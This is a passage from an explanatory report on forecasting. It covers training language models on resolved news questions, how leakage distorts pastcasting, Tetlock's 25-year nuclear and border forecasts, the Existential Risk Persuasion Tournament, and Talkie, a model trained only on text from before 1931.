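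Murphy's temperature forecasts fit this argument well. Few people would look up 270 past days to answer one question about the weather in Mont-de-Marsan, and counting them produced a better forecast than a leading AI system did. But it was obvious which past cases to count. On the WorldAtlas question, the model first used the base rate of how often attempts to rename places succeed, which led to a 5% forecast that it abandoned one step later. It was more useful to look at how long sites with fixed maps take to update them. Choosing between the two base rates still took judgment, and four of the five runs never reached that choice.

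De Neufville also lists faults in current agents. They are sometimes overconfident, they miss connections that other forecasters would make, and they cannot read some web pages that people can. The last fault may matter more than it seems, since a better search service helped the AIA Forecaster about as much as nine extra runs did. It should also be among the easiest to fix.

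## Training AI on past events: how much there is to learn from

Most of the forecasting systems described so far use general-purpose language models. Developers can also train a model specifically to forecast by asking it about events whose outcomes they already know and rewarding it for accuracy. A model's training text ends at a date called its knowledge cutoff, so the model hasn't learned what happened later. Developers can therefore use events after that date as practice questions, without waiting for new events to happen.

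### Turning news into practice questions

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, built a training set of about 52,000 such questions. They started with 248,321 English-language articles that five news outlets, including Forbes and CNN, published between June 2023 and April 2025. A language model wrote three questions from each article. One of these questions is who will become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025, and the answer is Yulia Svyrydenko.

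The researchers preferred questions answered with a name or place to yes-or-no questions. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions is right about half the time, so training on them would often reward bad reasoning. A second language model checked the questions, and about 7% were kept.

| Filtering step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| All questions written | 744,963 |
| Keep those with a clear answer, supported by the article | 295,274 |
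| Keep the best one from each article | 157,260 |
| Rewrite or drop those that reveal the answer | 150,500 |
| Drop unsuitable answer types, such as numbers | 62,279 |
| Keep those that resolved after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

More than 40% of the questions that reached the fourth step contained the answer in their own text. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on 30,000 unfiltered questions, its forecasts got worse, probably because it learned to look for these giveaways. Once they removed the giveaways, training improved the forecasts, and 10,000 questions that had passed every filter worked at least as well as 30,000 with only the giveaways removed. *Curating the Future*, the 2026 conference version of the paper, emphasizes this result more.

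### Using a scoring rule as the reward

Chandak and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small model with 8 billion adjustable numbers. For each question, the model was given up to five extracts from news published at least a month before the resolution date. It then produced eight answers, each with a guess and a probability that the guess was right. Another model marked the guesses, and the training program adjusted Qwen3-8B to make answers with above-average rewards more likely.

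The reward includes a version of the Brier score in which higher is better:

score = 1 − (1 − q)² for a right guess, and −q² for a wrong one

If the guess has a chance p of being right and the model states a confidence of q, the expected score is 2pq − q². This is highest when q = p, so the model does best by giving its real confidence. The expected score is then p².

This score gives a model little reason to guess on hard questions. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 on average, compared with 0 for answering "Unknown" with no confidence. A model trained on this score alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. The researchers therefore added a full point for every right guess, which raised the average score for the 10% guess to 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The extra point doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, q, so the model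 still has no reason to misstate it.

### How much training helped

On 207 questions from The Guardian about July 2025, three months after the training articles end, the share of correct guesses rose from about 36% to 43%. These figures may be slightly inflated, because the researchers also used the questions to choose their training method. For the final test, they kept back 302 questions from other news outlets about May to August 2025. The trained model got 33% of them right and scored better than GPT-OSS-120B, a model about 15 times as large. But GPT-OSS-120B was clearly better on 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

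Some of the improvement came from lower confidence. One question was which country would face a new 25% US tariff by 30 July 2025. The answer was India, but the untrained model predicted South Korea with 85% confidence. Late in training it was still wrong, but only 30% confident, so its penalty fell from 0.72 to 0.09 even though it had not learned anything useful about India.

Mantic trained the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, from March 2026, reports that the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8 on the 0-to-100 scale used for Murphy's system, marginally ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. This is the specially trained model in Mantic's best five-run team. Without Mantic's research and tools, training added only 3 points instead of 7.

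Chandak and colleagues ran the stricter of the two tests, using only events later than their model's training questions. Mantic's training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, while its test questions came from a tournament in the second quarter of 2025. The test questions were new to the model, but it had trained on outcomes from the following months and may have learned some of the answers from them. For example, the model could learn from a question about whether a ceasefire will last until December that the parties had signed one.

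An earlier study, *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), trained a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions until it matched or beat o1, then one of OpenAI's leading models. Several teams have therefore succeeded in training models on outcomes, using different questions. How much more this training can improve forecasts depends partly on how much models can learn from past events.

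### Practice questions expire

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) drew its sample from more than 600,000 resolved markets on Polymarket alone, but a developer can safely use only questions that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that this window was shrinking because companies were releasing models more often and with more recent cutoffs. A newer model may already know the answers to last year's questions, so developers have to keep finding new ones.

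Many of the remaining questions are unsuitable. Some on the play-money market Manifold, such as "Will I lift weights today?", attracted fewer than 12 forecasters. Questions with so few forecasters made up more than half of the 1,000 to 6,000 that Manifold resolved each month in the second half of 2024.

### Why 10,000 questions are not 10,000 lessons

Questions from the same period also share causes. The 2024 US presidential election affected later questions about tariffs, student loans and wars, and the COVID-19 pandemic affected almost everything in 2020. A model trained on one period may learn how that period turned out instead of how to forecast.

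Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden coin. Every event in a period has a two-thirds chance of happening if the coin lands heads and a one-third chance if it lands tails. A forecaster who doesn't know how the coin landed should forecast 50%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.25. If the coin landed heads, training on thousands of events from that period would teach a model to forecast 67%, which scores 0.22 there. But the coin may land tails in the next period, where the same forecast would score 0.33. Averaged over both kinds of period, the trained model scores 0.28, worse than if it had always forecast 50%.

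The formula for repeated state results in elections gives a rough measure of the loss. If n outcomes have an average correlation of ρ, they contain as much information about an overall frequency as

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent outcomes.

| Questions | Worth if ρ = 0.001 | Worth if ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 99 |
| 100,000 | 990 | 100 |

If the correlation between questions is only 0.01, going from 10,000 questions to 100,000 adds about as much information as one independent question. In the coin example the correlation is 1/9, so events from a single period, however many there are, can't provide more information than nine independent events.

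Nobody has measured the average correlation for a large training set, and the formula underestimates how much a model can learn about some things. For example, how to read a central bank's announcement may not depend on who won an election. The model that Chandak and colleagues trained improved on events after its training period, so some of what it learned lasted. But the test began immediately after that period, under the same US president. A test several years later, or on several separate periods, would better show how much of the skill lasts.

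### Slow feedback, rare events and missing facts

Developers cannot score a ten-year forecast made today until 2036, so a model cannot learn from its result before then. Training on past events avoids that wait, but the model's knowledge cutoff still limits how long the forecasts can be. If the cutoff was nine months ago, developers can set and score forecasts of up to nine months. Longer forecasts require a model trained only on much older text.

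Rare events give a model few examples to learn from and only a weak reward for accuracy. Suppose an event has a 1% chance and a model's forecast is 2%. The forecast is double the true risk, but the error worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0001. By the method used for tournaments, a gap of that size would need about 1,500 independent questions to be statistically significant, and only about 15 of the events would happen. There are nowhere near 1,500 cases comparable to a war between nuclear powers.

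Other lessons are missing from the data because the decisive fact was private or nobody wrote it down. A model can learn from news reports how often ministers in a given position resign, but not which of them have secretly decided to. Chandak and colleagues found that their trained model failed most often because the articles it received lacked the necessary information, although some of that information was public elsewhere. Reuters and the Associated Press, for instance, do not allow the news archive that the researchers used to copy their articles.

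### Pastcasting and the FiveThirtyNine claim

Pastcasting is forecasting events that have already resolved, with later information blocked. It gives developers feedback in hours instead of months when they train and test models. Its main danger is leakage, where information from after the forecast date reaches the forecaster.

An early claim of superhuman forecasting shows why leakage matters. In 2024 researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, presented a forecasting system called FiveThirtyNine in the paper *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*. The system combined OpenAI's GPT-4o with web search, and the researchers based their claim on pastcasting.

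Critics soon disputed the result. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, list the main flaws they found in this and similar claims from 2024. Some studies used too few questions to support their conclusions. Some included events that had resolved before the model's knowledge cutoff, so the model could remember the answers. In others, web searches returned pages written after the outcome.

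Danny Halawi, who had built an earlier AI forecaster, questioned whether GPT-4o's knowledge stopped at its official cutoff of October 2023. Paleka and colleagues later tested a version of the model by asking when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. At first it did not identify a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This suggests that its knowledge extended past October but does not prove it, because newspapers in October were already discussing a November meeting.

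FiveThirtyNine had a filter that removed articles containing obvious information from after the forecast date. Paleka and colleagues point out that such a filter misses some pages and can also accidentally help the AI. An article that was later updated may originally have pointed to the wrong outcome. If the filter removes it, the AI doesn't see a misleading report that a forecaster at the time would have read.

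Even a small leak of answers can make an AI system appear to match superforecasters when it doesn't. If a system's true Brier score is 0.20 and leakage gives it the answer to one question in ten, its measured score improves to 0.18. That 0.02 improvement is larger than the gap between superforecasters and the best AI system on ForecastBench in March 2026.

### How later information gets in

Sometimes a question's inclusion in a test reveals the answer. In 2021 someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A researcher running a pastcasting test in 2025 can include that question only because she died in 2022. If she had been alive, nobody would have known the answer until 2026. A forecaster who knows the date of the test can therefore infer that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset had resolved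 early in this way, and at least 10% in another were trivial for similar reasons.

Questions written from news articles have a related problem, because journalists mostly report things that happened. One dataset includes a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a specific block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the answer is almost certainly yes. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on this dataset without giving it any news, and it chose the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

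Chandak and colleagues' careful filtering didn't remove this problem entirely. One of their questions is which Australian state, besides New South Wales, a forecast "second surge" of rain will affect on Wednesday night. The model could read only news from at least a month earlier, but the question itself revealed the storm.

Search engines also leak information about later events, even with a date limit. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, a year before the attack on the US Capitol, and got prominent results about American politics. One page had the wrong date. Another, which explained the Electoral College, was old, but the search engine probably ranked it highly because of what happened later, and checking page dates cannot fix that.

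The order of training questions can also leak answers. A model that learns who won an election and then practises on a question about the earlier primaries can infer the answer from the election result. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but the model then practises only on events that come soon after those it has just learned about. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between training on sorted and shuffled questions, so this kind of leak may matter less in practice than the others.

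Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which models told to forget later events still behaved differently from models that had never learned about them. But remembered facts don't always raise scores. In Li and colleagues' own test, without web search, four Claude models did no better on questions that resolved before 2025 than on those that resolved on or after 30 June 2025. The two sets contained different questions, so this is weak evidence that the models remembered little.

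### Building a library that stops on a given date

Developers of newer tests try to recreate what a forecaster could have read at the time. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) set 287 questions as of 1 July 2026, all of which had resolved by mid-September. AI systems could search an archive of about 20 million news pages, all saved before 1 July. The archive's search program ranks pages using only statistics from the archive, so later events cannot affect the order of results.

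The systems could also search the live web, but a language model checked every page for later information and withheld 16% of them. The model was given neither the question nor the answer, because with the answer it might have removed a genuine prediction for being right. The researchers had 3,087 pages reviewed again with more reasoning, and only 14 of those the model had passed revealed later events.

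Search raised the Brier Index scores of all eight models tested, by an average of 3.4 points. Searching the saved archive alone produced about four fifths of the gain, so leaks from the live web can explain little of it. Without any search, the best model scored 55, only 5 points better than always answering 50%, which suggests that the models had not memorized the outcomes.

The test still has weaknesses. The question writers could see the outcomes of some events, and all 287 questions start from a single day, so their outcomes share many causes. On the 232 written questions in an earlier version of the test, which started from 1 March 2026, searching the archive made two of three models' forecasts slightly worse. The models could search or open pages at most 20 times per question, compared with 100 in the main test, but the result is still a reason not to rely on one date.

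### What more data could change

Writing more questions is the cheapest improvement. Chandak and colleagues spent about $2,200 on their training set of 52,000 questions. When they trained another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on increasingly large portions of the set, it was still improving at the largest portion. Questions from more countries would help more than further questions about Washington, because a court case in India and an election in Peru share fewer causes than two events in Washington do. But new questions about 2025, however many, can't show how events would have gone under a different US president.

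Lee and colleagues suggest adding invented events, which would not be limited by a knowledge cutoff. These could give a model practice in reasoning about rare situations, but someone has to decide how each event ends. As with simulated elections, the model would learn the assumptions behind those decisions rather than how often such events happen.

Paid data could supply some of the missing facts, such as news from agencies that block free copying. Private records can also provide much more independent lessons. Lightning Rod, a company that trains forecasting models, turns doctors' notes into questions and takes the answers from later entries in the same patient's record. One patient's recovery usually has little to do with another's, so 10,000 patients come much closer to providing 10,000 separate lessons than 10,000 political questions do. However, a model trained on these records would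 learn mostly about medicine, and it is unclear how much that would help it forecast a coup.

New measurements can improve forecasts as soon as they reveal something important about the present. They take longer to help with training, because a survey that starts today has no past results to learn from. Rare events and long horizons are the hardest limits to overcome, because spending more does not shorten the wait for outcomes. Saving dated copies of web pages and statistics now would let developers in 2036 test ten-year forecasts from 2026 without relying on a search engine's dates. Developers would also need a model whose training text stops in 2026.

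## Forecasts over years and decades: politics and AI progress

Someone who makes a 25-year forecast today won't learn the result until 2051, but a few researchers started long enough ago to have results already. By 1988 Philip Tetlock, who later co-led the Good Judgment Project, was collecting experts' predictions for a study called Expert Political Judgment. Most of the predictions were for one to five years ahead. Experts forecasting in their own field struggled to beat experts from other fields. They also had trouble forecasting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic figures better than a rule that assumed past frequencies would continue.

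*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes a 2009 passage in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued that Tetlock's experts had done no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasting because history is so complex: "The task is simply impossible." They asked readers to imagine that the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The 20th century would have been very different, but nobody can say how. In their view, people develop trustworthy intuitions only where the same signs reliably lead to the same outcomes and feedback is quick and clear. Firefighting meets the first condition fairly well, but long-term politics hardly meets it.

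This conclusion went further than the evidence. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) points out that the original research did not test whether forecasting beyond five years was futile, and that the experts had beaten random guessing. The thought experiment also allows exceptions. Without Hitler, Germany would have had a different leader in 1940, but physicists would probably still have learned how to build an atomic bomb within a decade or two.

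Old predictions in books and reports rarely help to show how accurate long-range forecasts are. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that such predictions were often too vague to score. However, Tetlock also asked some of his experts for numerical forecasts up to 25 years ahead, and the last of these came due in 2022.

### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years ahead

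Thirteen people made long-range forecasts in 1988, and 34 did in 1997. Tetlock counted 4 of the first group and 11 of the second as experts on the spread of nuclear weapons because they had worked or published on it. Nine of the 1997 group were experts on secession and border disputes. The others were highly educated generalists, so the study compares experts with well-informed outsiders, not the general public.

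For each country on a list, the forecasters estimated the chance that it would officially declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chances that countries would lose territory to a breakaway movement or that a border would move through war or negotiation. Tetlock chose both topics to give forecasters a fair chance, since such changes are uncommon but not extremely rare. The lists left out countries like Iceland, for which the answer was obvious.

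India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea tested one in 2006. Because Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists, the three countries account for 5 changes in 42 forecasting questions over 25 years, or 12%. Borders changed in 9 of 40 cases (23%), including Sudan and Ukraine.

The table gives average Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale. The base-rate columns show the score from assigning every country a probability equal to the frequency observed in that period, which nobody could have known in advance.

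| Years ahead | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: experts | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

All the scores got worse with time, partly because more countries changed over 25 years than over 5. Comparing them with the base rate removes some of that effect. The nuclear experts' error was equal to the base rate's at 5 years and about half of it at 25. On borders, both groups' error was about a third lower than the base rate's at 5 and 10 years, but only about an eighth lower at 25.

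Tetlock and colleagues, in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), used a measure called AUC to test how well forecasters ranked the countries. AUC is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a country that changed than to one that did not, so guessing scores 0.5. Nuclear experts scored 0.98 at 5 years and 0.97 at 25, while the generalists fell from 0.93 to 0.89. Scores on borders fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

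The nuclear experts were hardly better calibrated than the generalists, but they were much better at distinguishing countries that would test a weapon from those that would not. For the countries that later tested one, their average 25-year forecast was 72%, compared with the generalists' 52%. They also gave lower probabilities to most of the countries that did not. They gave Taiwan 1% where the generalists gave 7%, and Iraq 37% where the generalists gave 49%. Their worst miss was Iran, at 52%. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. North Korea's first test came nine years later.

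Tetlock and colleagues suspect that a few questions would be enough to reproduce these forecasts: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it sees a threat to its existence, whether allies or treaties could reassure it, and whether sanctions, force or aid could make it stop. Borders change for much more varied reasons, and few specialists know the separatist politics of Sri Lanka, Nigeria and Canada equally well. The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested in a commentary that expertise helps most when causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone sees them.

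### How much the 25-year study can show

The evidence is much weaker than the thousands of individual forecasts suggest. The main comparison of experts and generalists on nuclear weapons uses 126 combinations of country, starting year and horizon. A country went nuclear in only ten of these, and the ten come from just three countries. Pakistan accounts for five of them, and its tests followed India's in the same year. A significance test that treats the 126 combinations as independent therefore overstates how certain the experts' advantage is.

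The forecasters might also have scored better with more time and a finer probability scale. Most of them completed all the nuclear forecasts in about an hour. They could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, so 65% of all their forecasts were zero.

Tetlock and colleagues checked whether the result depended on luck by rescoring the forecasts as if history had gone differently. If Iran had built a bomb, the experts' lead would have been slightly larger. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had also built bombs, the experts' lead in Brier score would have shrunk from 0.03 to 0.02.

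The scores for the 1997 forecasts of nuclear war depended much more on luck. The nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the generalists at 13%. None was used, so the experts scored better. If one had been used by 2007, the generalists would have done better, scoring 0.73 on the 10- and 25-year forecasts combined against the experts' 0.85 (lower is better). One 25-year period without nuclear use can't show which group was closer to the real risk.

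The study also suggests how an AI system could improve forecasts without knowing more about the world. Averaging people's forecasts helped most at 25 years, where a simple average slightly outperformed a more complex method designed to combine different pieces of information. This suggests that the forecasters disagreed mainly because of noise, which language models can reduce with little computing.

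They could also avoid a common mistake about how risk builds up. If an event has a chance f of happening in each period, its chance of happening at least once in n periods is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A forecaster who gives 20% for the next five years should therefore give 36% for ten years and 67% for 25, provided the risk stays constant. Most people who started at 10% or higher raised their later forecasts by less than the formula gives, and the nuclear experts came closest to it. The average difference was about 8 percentage points. When the formula is correct, an error of that size adds 0.0064 to the expected Brier score, which is small compared with the 0.15 that forecasters scored on borders.

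### When the distant future is easier to predict

Some outcomes are easier to predict over decades than over months. For example, Treisman found that economic development predicts democratization better over long periods than over short ones. Over decades, a steady influence builds up while temporary shocks partly cancel out.

Suppose a country's income grows by 2 percentage points a year on average, and random shocks give each year's growth a standard deviation of 3 points. Over n years, expected growth adds up to 2n points, but the standard deviation of the total is only 3√n. The probability that the country will be richer than it is today therefore rises with time.

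In the last column of the table, the forecaster is also unsure of the average growth rate, with a standard deviation of 1 point. An error in that rate repeats every year, so the standard deviation of the total becomes √(9n + n²).

| Years ahead | Chance of being richer, growth rate known | Chance of being richer, growth rate uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 74% |
| 5 | 93% | 88% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 96% |

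With an uncertain growth rate, the forecast never goes above 98%, no matter how far ahead it is made. Shocks cause most of the uncertainty over one year, but most of it over 25 years comes from not knowing the trend.

Neither column helps predict whether a recession will begin in a particular year, because forecasting such a turning point requires knowing when the shocks will come. Chaos similarly limits forecasts of day-by-day weather, but not of the seasons. The nuclear questions were in between. A 25-year forecast about North Korea mostly required judging whether it would build a bomb, while a five-year forecast also required judging when.

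A slow-moving variable can also suddenly speed up. Someone in 1988 who extrapolated the rate of border changes from previous decades would have missed the break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia soon afterwards. Tetlock and colleagues expect accuracy to fall faster when base rates are unstable. They project that forecasts of border changes would do no better than always saying 50% at a horizon of just over 50 years, while nuclear experts would still do better than that at 100 years. But they based these projections on curves fitted to only three horizons in a fairly calm period, and always saying 50% is a poor strategy for rare events.

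Forecasters can partly avoid the problem by updating their forecasts. In a class that Edge (2015) published, Tetlock recommended watching for early signs of each possible future and revising the list of signs every year. This turns one 25-year forecast into a series of shorter ones, but it doesn't help someone who must decide now whether to build a power station.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

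In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts about threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some of the 172 questions resolved within a few years, and others concerned events as late as 2100. The tournament's organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts because they wanted to know whether people who disagreed could change one another's minds.

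In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. The researchers suggest that people may look mainly for evidence that supports their existing views when no result will soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, which fits this explanation but would also fit a sincere belief that the danger lies further ahead.

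The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes for the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the progress that AI actually made.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
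| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the two groups' median forecasts were 320,000 and 600,000 tonnes. The forecasters were therefore not generally sceptical of new technology.

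Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that moved slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not reliably beat the trend rule.

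The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-range warnings to trust, but it found almost no correlation between that accuracy and views about risks by 2100. Short-run skill may still matter for distant forecasts. The participant groups' average scores were too close to distinguish the groups well, and a score based partly on forecasts of hydrogen prices may have little to do with judging the danger of AI. Even a clear correlation would not have shown which views about 2100 were right.

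More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Why forecasters keep underestimating AI

The misses continued after 2025. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave about a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, according to Astral Codex Ten. Each of the seven problems carries a $1 million prize. That November, researchers used AI to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

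Some experts think these failures may be a single piece of bad luck. AI abilities tend to improve together, so forecasters who underestimate overall progress will be wrong on many questions at once. If the four AI outcomes in the tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. If one common cause drove them all, the chance could have been as high as 2.3%, the probability the superforecasters gave the least likely outcome. That is still unlikely, but a forecaster who answers questions in many fields should expect a miss like this occasionally.

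Other experts blame the forecasters' method. Good forecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust it a little. In 2022 no AI had come close to an Olympiad gold, so this method gave a low estimate. Someone who reasoned from scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably with more computing and data, could have given a higher one. In most fields, forecasters who rely on one big idea do worse than those who rely on base rates, but AI may be an exception while the scaling trend lasts.

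Common causes can't fully explain misses that continue from year to year, because a good forecaster learns from each surprise, and the next error should be equally likely to go in either direction. The people who gave 5% in 2026 already knew about the Olympiad result, so if the 2.3% and the 5% were both correct, the chance of both events happening was their product, about 1 in 870, however strongly AI abilities are correlated. This calculation is too harsh on the forecasters, because different groups made the two forecasts and people cite them because they failed. Still, one unlucky draw is a less convincing explanation than it was in 2025.

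The evidence therefore favours the second reading, though it does not provide a better method. Trusting a big idea would have helped with the Olympiad, but trusting the idea that clean technology always gets cheaper would have made the hydrogen forecasts even worse. During 2025 the simulated AI timelines, which depend heavily on assumed growth curves, moved to later dates, and during 2026 they moved to earlier ones. Forecasters would need to know in advance which new trends will continue, and they cannot learn this from base rates or growth curves.

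Superforecasters may be adjusting their forecasts of AI progress. In a February 2026 survey described by Good Judgment, their median forecast was that AI would beat the ForecastBench superforecaster score by 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2033 for the public. The best AI systems matched that score within five months of the survey.

AI forecasters can't easily avoid this problem either. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute told Scott Alexander that asking an AI to adopt the view that AI will advance quickly doesn't work, because it raises its estimates on all AI questions without working out what the view implies for each.

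### Testing AI on the decades after 1930

No AI system has a scored record of forecasts made 5, 10 or 25 years ahead. ForecastBench began in 2024, so its first five-year forecasts will not come due until 2029. The study of nuclear weapons and borders tested only human forecasters.

One proposed way to avoid the wait is to train a model only on old text and ask it about later events. The largest attempt so far is Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of English published before 1931. Its sources include books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. Its makers chose that cutoff because later works were still under copyright in the United States when they built it.

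In Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, the makers describe an early test with nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from The New York Times. They measured how surprising each was to the model. A language model gives a probability to any piece of text, and the surprise in bits is

−log₂(probability)

Dividing this by the length of the text makes long and short descriptions comparable. Events after 1930 were more surprising than earlier ones. Surprise rose most sharply for the 1950s and 1960s and then levelled off.

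This result doesn't yet measure forecasting. Even if the model predicted space travel, it would assign a low probability to a sentence about a television broadcast from space because of the vocabulary. The levelling off could mean that the model had reached the limit of what it could predict, or just that the language of 1970 and 2000 differed about equally from its training text.

Comparing two sentences that differ only in the outcome would come closer to a forecast. If "the Democrats won the 1932 election" has 40 bits of surprise and the same sentence about the Republicans has 42, the first is four times as likely. That gives the Democrats an 80% chance if those are the only two possibilities, and researchers could score that probability in the usual way.

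### Contamination and thin archives

Some information from after 1930 leaked into Talkie. An earlier version could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his laws, and the current one still contains some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can get into the training data when a document has the wrong publication date or an old book has a modern introduction. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still outputs "Digitized by Google". Talkie's developers used a program to filter out documents with anachronisms, but it missed some.

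Leaks of this kind would make distant forecasts look better than they are, especially forecasts of the most famous events. A model that has read one footnote about a divided Germany may seem to have foreseen the Cold War. Talkie's chat version has a further risk of leaks because its makers used a modern Claude model to judge its answers during training, so the version without chat training is safer for tests.

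Scoring above chance on questions about the past doesn't prove that a model's training text contained the answers. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) asked models about past US economic growth and gave them only a date. Models whose training text ended too early to contain the answer still reached an AUC of up to 0.64, compared with 0.5 for guessing, because they had general expectations about different periods. The researchers recommend comparing a suspect model with one that cannot know the answers, using the same questions. They also found that a common test of whether a model has seen a document mostly detects the document's age and type.

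Thin and damaged archives cause the opposite error, making the model a worse forecaster than a well-read person of the time. All of Talkie's training text came from scans of paper, and scanning software makes mistakes. In its makers' experiments, a model trained on ordinary scanned text learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on text that people had typed out. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer AI transcription makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts, which contaminate the training text.

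Archives in other languages are much smaller. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) gathered 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, a tiny fraction of the English text used to train Talkie. A model with so little text from Central Europe might fail to predict the invasion of Poland because it wasn't trained on the Polish and German newspapers of the time, even if the invasion was predictable.

Talkie is also far weaker than the models that now match superforecasters. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, its two versions scored 20 and 23, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98. The version without chat training did much better when it was scored on which answers it gave the highest probability, rather than on answers it wrote, which is another reason to compare paired sentences. Talkie's makers estimate that they could collect more than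 a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT. If Talkie forecast badly, researchers could not tell whether the 1950s were unpredictable or the model was too weak. Testing a series of larger models would help, because if forecasts still improve with model size, they have not yet reached a limit.

More recent cutoffs would reduce the shortage of text. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Malamud, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes models of up to 4 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of web text, with a separate cutoff for each month from 2013 to 2024. The earliest can already be tested on forecasts over more than ten years. But these models are also small, and their forecasts all cover the same recent history, in which one pandemic affected almost everything. Models with earlier cutoffs offer more variety. Ranke-4B, a family of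 models trained by economic historians, has cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, so its forecasts could start before either world war or after both.

Researchers would need to choose the questions as carefully as the models. The New York Times descriptions include only things that happened, so a model could score well on similar yes-or-no questions by always predicting something dramatic. Tetlock's method of asking the same question about every country on a list avoids this problem. Researchers could ask Talkie for the chance that each border in a 1930 atlas would move within 25 years, then score its forecasts for all of them, including the borders that did not move.

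## Life outcomes, sport and film: estimates of how much can be predicted

To measure how predictable human affairs are, researchers need many similar cases with known outcomes. Family surveys, social media, sport and films provide enough of them, unlike 25-year political forecasts. Three studies have used such cases to estimate how much of an outcome anyone could predict in advance.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

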